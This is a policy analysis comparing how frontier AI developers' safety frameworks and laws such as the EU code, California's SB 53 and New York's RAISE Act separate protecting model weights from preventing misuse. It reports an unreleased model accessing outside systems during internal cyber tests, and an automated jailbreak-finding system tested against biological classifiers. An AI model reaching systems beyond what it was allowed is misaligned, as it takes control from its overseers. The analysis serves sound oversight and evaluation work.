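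OpenAI's requirements depend on the type of capability. According to AI Lab Watch's commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability either in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity requires security controls, and also safeguards against misuse if OpenAI offers the model to outsiders. High capability in AI self-improvement requires only security controls. OpenAI and Anthropic thus agreed in 2025 that a model able to speed up AI research called for better protection of its weights but not necessarily for stricter checks on customers.

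The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, also has separate measures for security and deployment. Its thresholds are called critical capability levels. It uses RAND's scale more directly than the other two companies' policies do, recommending security in line with SL2 for models that reach its levels for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research.

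One possible reason to guard a model that helps with weapons less strictly than one that helps with research is that whoever steals an automated researcher could use it to build further models without the original developer's safeguards. But SL2 is weak protection for a model that could help with mass killing, since a criminal syndicate would be expected to get past it.

| Company and goal | Capability that triggers the duty | Attacker or user named | Evidence promised |
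|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weights | High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | No fixed grade of thief | An assessment by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, misuse | High in biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, when outsiders get access | For weapons, people with basic technical training | An assessment by the same group |
| Google DeepMind, weights | Its levels for misuse and for AI research | The attackers that SL2, SL3 or SL4 should stop | Google DeepMind's own judgement |
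| Google DeepMind, misuse | Its levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | For weapons, people with low to medium resources | A written safety case that a company body approves before general release |

Most of this evidence comes from inside the companies. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Outsiders have since begun to play a larger part. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. A good result would give customers useful evidence about safe use but little about protection against theft.

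OpenAI's framework has also become outdated quickly. In April 2025, the company had not specified what a Critical model would require. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical model, Astra. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already preparing another version of the framework by then. An auditor should therefore note the date of the version behind any claim and check what the company has announced since.

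### What laws and public guidance require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. NIST's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is voluntary.

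| Text | Whom it concerns | On weights | On harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Companies that sign it and have models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Keep risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" acceptable | Keep systemic risks acceptable, for example by filtering requests or giving access in stages |
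| SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and annual revenue over $500 million | Describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer" | Describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as "expert-level assistance" with weapons |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers, much as in California | Largely follows California | Largely follows California |
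| NIST draft, January 2025 | Any developer that chooses to use it | Manage the risk of model theft, one of seven objectives | The subject of the whole document |

The EU code separates the two goals most clearly, with one commitment on safety measures and another on security. Each company that signs must define a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. A company that leaves every employee with access to the weights out of its goal, as ASL-3 does, might find this requirement hard to meet. An earlier draft of the code required companies to meet at least RAND's SL3. The final text lets them define the goal themselves, which is more flexible but makes companies' goals harder to compare.

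The code also exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent public harm, since a thief would gain little. It would not address Larkfield's risk of losing its product to a rival.

California's law requires developers to describe their security practices but sets no minimum standard for them. A developer that honestly described weak protection and then followed its description might comply with that clause. The benefit is that outsiders can see the promise and the state can fine a company that breaks it.

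SB 53's definitions are narrower than its general language. The law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident, which a developer must report, only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Larkfield would therefore not have to report the theft by the engineer who took its model to a rival. The EU code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days.

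The attack on the water utility would probably also fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, however much damage it did. The definition covers a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. Larkfield's customer assembled the code and ran it, so a person was in charge throughout. A developer could therefore follow the law without planning for this kind of misuse, which hackers already attempt.

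New York's legislature first passed a version of its act that combined the two goals. It required developers to describe protections that would reduce the risk of "unauthorized access to, or misuse of" their models. This wording treated misuse as part of cybersecurity, so a developer might have complied by describing its firewalls well. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that replaced much of it with text from California's law. One remaining difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally gives them 15 days.

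NIST's draft treats theft as one of the ways misuse can happen, while RAND studied theft and mentioned misuse mainly as a consequence of it. NIST's approach suits readers who want to prevent harm to the public, because it covers every route to that harm. But like Anthropic's joint argument, it mostly leaves out thefts that harm only the developer.

Companies usually address these laws in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements separately, and warns that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and does not adopt any law's definition. A company can therefore use the same phrase to mean different things in two documents.

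### When each duty begins

A good commitment also specifies when it starts. Training software regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, so its weights can be stolen long before release. Misuse can't begin until someone uses the model, but the first users are usually employees, so it can also happen before the public has access.

| Stage | Weight confidentiality | Safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Protect every saved copy | Contain the model if training lets it act on other systems |
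| Internal use | Limit which staff and machines reach the weights | Monitor employees and the agents they run |
| Release | Protect the extra copies that serve customers | Add classifiers, account checks and review |
| Retirement | Continue until the developer deletes or publishes the weights | End when nobody can use the developer's copies |

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard and Anthropic had not met it, the company would pause the training of any model at least as capable. Once Anthropic met the Security Standard, training could continue even if the company had not yet met the Deployment Standard. Larkfield could copy this rule by requiring its security team's approval to start a training run and its safeguards team's approval to let anyone use the resulting model.

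Under OpenAI's framework, according to The Decoder, safeguards for High capability must be ready before deployment, and those for Critical capability during development. The framework is weaker on internal use. AI Lab Watch's summary ties misuse safeguards to external deployment. For large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability, it mentions only misalignment safeguards, which are probably required. Misalignment safeguards would do little to stop the Larkfield engineer who used an unrestricted model to attack a former employer. Anthropic's Deployment Standard expressly covered employees, and SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

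Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a passage that gives the main reasons as improving "the security guarding its model weights" and improving the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

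Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It also decided, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. So Anthropic required better protection of the weights before training and better filters before general release.

The first two delays affect Anthropic differently. It can keep using a finished model internally while customers wait, but a delay in pretraining postpones everything that follows. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic could extend the six-week delay if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

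Press coverage blurred these distinctions. The summary of Johnson's article describes a six-week delay to the model's release, meant to strengthen safeguards against hacking. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the release pause was meant to let "safety and security measures" keep up with development. Readers of either summary could easily conclude that Anthropic had taken one step for one reason.

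Harmful behaviour can also lead a company to pause training. In August 2026, eWeek reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests, and OpenAI wanted tighter limits on what its models could reach. The following month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run at the frontier.

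This is consistent with the rule that safe use begins with the first use. A model that can run programs and contact other computers during training is already in use, even if no customer or employee has given it a task. A commitment that begins "before deployment" would start too late for such a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment, which is a better way to divide the work.

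### Reading a claim such as "we meet SL3"

Suppose Larkfield announces, "We meet SL3." Someone deciding whether to rely on this should ask five questions:

1. Which goal does the claim cover? SL3 concerns theft of the weights, so the claim is no evidence that Larkfield can stop a dangerous customer.
2. Which attacker or user does it have in mind? SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but Larkfield may have left some insiders out.
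3. Which copies and routes does it include? The claim might cover Larkfield's own data centre and not the cloud companies that resell its model. For misuse, the equivalent gap would be a contractor platform without classifiers.
4. Who tested it, when, and with what access? A test by Larkfield's own staff last year is weaker evidence than a recent attempt by outsiders who had an employee's login.
5. What does it exclude? Exclusions often appear in a footnote or another document.

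Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* addresses both goals in a passage dated 22 February 2026. Anthropic writes that it hopes and expects its ASL-3 protections to remain sufficient to make a model robust to persistent attempts to misuse a potentially dangerous capability, and highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal its weights.

The passage clearly separates the two goals by giving each its own aim, but it is less clear about which people each aim covers. "Most attackers" is defined fairly precisely, but readers have to look in version 2.2 of the policy for the definition. The aim for misuse doesn't specify a kind of user. The surrounding text suggests people with basic technical backgrounds who want chemical or biological weapons, so the claim probably doesn't cover someone attacking a water utility.

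The most serious problem is that the biological classifiers were still off on Anthropic's contractor platforms on the date of the passage. Anthropic didn't know this in February, so its claim was presumably sincere, but the claim relied on classifiers that about 50,000 people could avoid without trying.

The February statement about copying model weights may also be out of date, since it may not cover data centres that opened later. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres because it was building more of its own.

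The roadmap says much more about testing against misuse than about testing against theft. Anthropic built an automated system to look for jailbreaks and compared it with people who had attacked Anthropic's biological classifiers for rewards between April and September 2026. The comparison tested eight forbidden questions against three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 pairs. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It needed one or two days, while the people had weeks or months.

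This is good evidence that Anthropic has become better at finding weaknesses. It is less reassuring about the classifiers, because an attacker who built a similar system might also find weaknesses in only a day or two. The roadmap describes no comparable contest for the weights. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected independent experts to test its security, but readers would need the test results to judge how well that security worked.

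The exclusions are large. The Security Standard leaves out certain employees and states, and Anthropic says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The words "hope and expect" also make the passage a forecast, so it is not proof that Anthropic's models are secure against theft or misuse.

Larkfield could make a claim that is easier to check: "In October, an outside team with an employee's login spent eight weeks trying to copy our weights from our two data centres and failed. We did not test staff who are allowed to load the weights, or the cloud company that resells our model." It would need a separate statement about misuse, listing which routes to the model had classifiers running, what kinds of request testers tried, and how many of those requests got through.
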